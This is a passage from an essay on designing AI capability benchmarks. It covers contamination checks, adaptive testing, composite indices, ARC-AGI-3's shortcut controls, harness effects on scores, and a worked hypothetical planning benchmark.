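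The evidence for hybrid benchmarks comes from examples and economic theory, since no experiment has compared them with fully public ones. In one economic model that Truong and colleagues cite, a worker knows that one of two performance measures will count for more, but not which one, so they put effort into both. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know how the parts of a benchmark are weighted may have less reason to train for only one of them.

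A secret scoring method makes the headline score impossible to explain. Truong and colleagues want to keep scoring rules secret partly because of Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Its prompts change constantly, but its ranking formula is public. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of one model there and published only the strongest. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high by luck alone. Requiring developers to publish every version they test would prevent this without hiding the formula.

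Private items also require trust in whoever holds them. NIST keeps the images in its face recognition test secret, but it has no product to sell. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and also sells training data, and outsiders can't check whether its customers received data resembling the test. Outsiders looked for faulty items in the SWE-bench family, but they can't do that with private items. Publishing retired items would help, but people would already have used the scores by the time any mistakes were found.

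### Comparing public and private scores

In a paired design, the designer splits one pool of items at random and publishes half. A model that has memorised public items should do better on that half. Truong and colleagues cite a similar comparison, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups had been equally hard, the chance of all ten successes falling among the older problems would be about 1 in 185,000. However, these problems were not split at random, so the recent ones may also have been harder.

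Most gaps are less obvious. If a model scores about 70% on each of two 200-item sets, the difference between the scores has a 95% margin of error of about nine points, so the comparison would miss a small leak.

A random split also can't detect practised routines, because both halves have the same structure. Designers could instead give the private set a new structure and add a third set that is private but built like the public one. The third set would show how much of any gap between public and private scores comes from memorised items.

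### Fewer items, or one scale for many benchmarks

Adaptive testing needs fewer items to produce a precise score. It selects items that the model has about an even chance of solving, because those are the most informative.

1. Run many models on a large pool of items to estimate each item's difficulty.
2. Give the new model an item of medium difficulty.
3. Update the estimate of its ability after each answer.
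4. Choose the unused item that would be most informative at that ability.
5. Stop when the margin of error is small enough.

Suppose difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3, all items separate models equally sharply, and the new model's ability is 3. An average item from the pool gives 0.083 units of information, and one whose difficulty matches the model's ability gives 0.25. The adaptive test therefore needs about a third as many items, if the pool has enough hard ones.

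Adaptive testing makes scores harder to explain. Every model gets about half its items right, so the percentages don't show which model is better, and readers have to trust an estimate of ability. Two models may also answer different items, which makes comparing them less precise than if both had answered the same ones. The most informative items appear most often, so they are the most exposed to leaks, and a remembered answer to a leaked item will inflate the ability estimate. Adaptive testing suits a large private pool of items whose designers have already ruled out the main shortcuts.

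Composite indices go in the other direction and combine results from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using a method that now underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method treats each benchmark like a single item in item response theory. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

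score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. The researchers had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, but overlapping results let them compare models that had never taken the same test. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the leading models improved by about 0.55 a year.

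Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from their index values, and several did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Publishing these deviations beside the index would give readers a rough profile of each model with little extra work.

Deviations from the formula cannot reveal a fault that all the benchmarks share. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a model with a capability of 1 should score 73%. If leaked answers raise this to 82%, its capability will appear to be 1.5. If leaks have inflated its other scores to match, the formula will fit perfectly and the model will look about 11 months further ahead than it is.

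### Simple games with unfamiliar rules

The ARC-AGI series is meant to test a broad claim about intelligence with items that are themselves easy to understand. (It is unrelated to ARC, the science questions discussed earlier.) The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as mirroring every shape, and apply it to a new grid. Since each puzzle has its own rule, a solver can't succeed by remembering earlier answers.

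The first two versions of ARC-AGI had private test sets, but the private puzzles resembled the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how developers could exploit this. They could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, the private ones would no longer be new to the model, even though none had leaked.

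The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the codes used in ARC-AGI's files, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the codes. The model had evidently trained on ARC-AGI data, but this doesn't show how much its score benefited. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on this year's competition, describes a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Narrow practice may therefore be enough to earn about a third of the points.

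ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers built in several safeguards against shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Control in ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Random play | A random player should solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, apart from the easy first levels |
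| Knowledge from elsewhere | Games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and designers avoid copying existing games |
| A routine that works on several games | Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate programs |
| Practice on the public games | The other 110 games are private and mostly work in different ways |
| Trying everything | The score falls as the number of moves rises |

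The designers also released a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying people's moves. This negative control for the public set shows why the official leaderboard relies on private games.

### What does 100% mean?

The ARC-AGI-3 score is less simple than the games. If a typical successful person needs h moves to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

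(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. Later levels count for more, and the headline is the average over all games. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets only 25% for a level. A headline of 50% could therefore come from a model that completes every level with about 1.4 times the human number of moves, or from one that matches people on half the games and can't play the rest. The first has learned every game and the second has learned half of them.

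The human comparison is also easy to misread. The foundation describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", which means that at least two of roughly ten people completed each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed the public games, which are easier than the private ones, in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and that 12 of 14 players failed to complete one of them.

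A rule that requires two successes also lets some hard games through. If each person has a 10% chance of completing a game, at least two people in a group of ten will complete it about 26% of the time. The human baseline, h, counts moves only from people who completed the level, so a score of 100% is well above what an average person would get. That baseline is a reasonable standard for efficiency, but the headline score should be reported with a human completion rate.

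At launch, no leading model scored above 0.5% on the private games used for testing commercial models. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Within eight months, the benchmark had stopped separating the best models. Scores would also rise quickly if models had gained the ability it tests, so the rise alone doesn't make it a bad test.

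### The same model at 63% and 99.9%

Much of the argument over these scores concerns the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Another harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

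The choice can change the ranking too. The standard scores of the other three models come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The adapter contains no information about the games, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much worse with similar settings. It reached only 38.3% after OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and condensed histories in July (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Astra's score depended on both the better memory and the model's ability to use it.

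The standard harness seems to impose the auxiliary demand of writing notes good enough to replace lost reasoning. Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned, while its adapter score never fell below 96.7%. People in the human study could remember why they had made their last move, so the adapter is arguably closer to their situation. ARC Prize still thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the standard harness, and now publishes both results.

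In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them along with the cost. This seems right, because a specialised harness can contain human problem-solving that gets counted as the model's. When researchers built such a harness around three public games, it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a further one.

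ARC Prize runs a separate competition for specialised systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on its public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design and training. The score is useful evidence of what a well-built system can do, but it would mean something different for a model that nobody had prepared for the games.

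Labels also have to include which games a model played. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. Since the public games are easier by design, the gap isn't evidence of memorisation. But it complicates OpenAI's comparison of its 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, because the first figure apparently comes from the public games and the second from the private ones. Zeng and colleagues' own 99% also needs a label, because they used a stronger model to rerun games that had scored below 80 and kept the better result.

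Developers could also have raised the latest scores by training their models on imitations of the benchmark's games, much as they could with the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize wants to exclude such preparation from its official leaderboard, but no one can detect it from the scores alone. Testing the same models on unfamiliar rules in another format, such as text, would help show whether it explains the scores. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. The benchmark's next version, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can invent new ideas.

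The series has mixed results on legibility. Anyone can play a public game and see what it requires, which is rare for a test of leading models. But few people can repeat the headline result, because the games behind it are private and Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000.

### Conditions on the headline

ARC-AGI-3 applies most of its controls to individual games before they enter the benchmark. A designer could also apply controls to the headline score and publish it only if they all come out as expected, with the full results underneath. A reader in a hurry would see one score, and its presence would mean that the main known shortcuts had failed.

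Some conditions apply to the benchmark, such as a do-nothing agent scoring close to zero, and others apply to a particular model, such as similar scores on public and private items. A model can fail the second kind by chance. If a model that should pass has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent conditions, it will fail at least one about 23% of the time. Reducing the chance to 1% for each condition lowers this to about 5%, but more small leaks will go undetected.

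Withholding a score also gives benchmark designers power over a company's publicity, so they should set the conditions for releasing it before they see any results. They should still publish the profile of a model that doesn't meet those conditions, since readers can learn from the failure.

### A planning benchmark, step by step

The following hypothetical benchmark combines several of these designs. It begins with the claim that the model can read rules it has not seen before and work out a valid plan of 8 to 12 dependent steps, in one attempt and without tools.

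In a typical puzzle, a robot has to move three crates from a yard to an attic. It carries one crate at a time, the lift works only when the cellar door is shut, and opening the yard gate also opens the cellar door. The model writes a list of moves. A simulator runs them and gives one point if all three crates arrive, so any valid plan passes. The grading is automatic and anyone can understand the result.

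Four rival explanations could account for a high score.

| Rival | Control | Result if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers solutions | 400 puzzles of four familiar types, half of them public | It does better on the public half |
| It has practised a routine for each familiar type | 400 private puzzles based on 100 new sets of rules | It does worse under new rules |
| It picks whichever move looks best at the time, without planning | A simple program that does exactly this | The program solves many puzzles |
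| It benefits from luck or faulty grading | Empty plans and random legal moves | These earn points |

The familiar puzzles form the core set, and those with new rules form the structurally varied set. Designers remove any puzzle that the simple program solves. This filter puts no particular model at a disadvantage because it is not a language model. A search program confirms that every remaining puzzle has a solution. Two people must also solve one puzzle from each new set of rules to show that the text is clear.

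An auxiliary-skill test protects against missing a capability that the model has. Each of its 200 questions gives the model new rules and a finished plan, then asks where the crates end up. Answering requires the model to understand the rules but not to plan. The whole benchmark has 1,000 items.

The headline result comes from the puzzles with new rules, because those match the claim. It might be "Solves 60% of planning puzzles with unfamiliar rules (±6 points)." The designers publish it only if the simple program, the random moves and the empty plans each solve at most 2% of those puzzles. The margin accounts for the correlation between puzzles that share the same rules. If that correlation is 0.2, the 400 puzzles give about as much precision as 250 independent ones.

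Suppose that the controls pass and two models get the same headline.

| Part | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **New rules (headline)** | **60%** | **60%** |
| Familiar types, public half | 65% | 92% |
| Familiar types, private half | 63% | 90% |
| Following a finished plan under new rules | 98% | 71% |

The two-point gaps are well within the noise, so neither model shows signs of having memorised the public puzzles. B is the better choice for a company whose problems resemble the familiar types, but the two models are currently equally useful for problems with new rules.

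B's fall from 90% to 60% may come largely from misunderstanding the new rules, rather than from relying on a practised routine. B misunderstands them in 29% of the auxiliary questions. If a misunderstanding always ruins the plan, B solves about 85% of the puzzles whose rules it understands (0.60 / 0.71), close to its score on familiar types. The same calculation gives A only 61%, so B may be better than A at planning but worse at understanding new rules.

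The designers could check this by explaining the rules to B more clearly and testing it again. If its score rose to about 85%, misreading would have been the obstacle. If it stayed near 60%, a practised routine would be the likelier explanation. Until then, the equal headline scores don't show that A and B plan equally well.

### What to cut first

The simulator and the control programs cost little to run. The expensive part is inventing 100 clear sets of rules and replacing them once models have seen them. ARC Prize needed an in-house game studio for similar work and tested 414 candidate games on people. With a tight budget, the designers could make cuts in this order:

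| Cut | Claim lost |
|---|---|
| Use two puzzles for each new set of rules instead of four | Some smaller differences between models, as the margin grows from about 6 to 7 points |
| Drop the familiar types | Whether a model depends on familiarity, and whether it remembers public puzzles |
| Drop the auxiliary test | That a low score reflects poor planning and not misread rules |
| Stop replacing the new rules | That the rules are unfamiliar |

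The first cut keeps all 100 sets of rules. Halving the number of sets and keeping four puzzles for each would save as many runs, but it would increase the margin to almost 9 points and cover fewer kinds of problem. However, it would save more of the designers' time, so a team short of writers might have to accept it.

The last cut is the most tempting because it saves the most work each year and makes old and new scores look comparable. But once developers have practised on the rules, the benchmark supports only a claim about those 100 kinds of puzzle. The designers would have to remove "unfamiliar" from the headline, even if every control program still scored zero.
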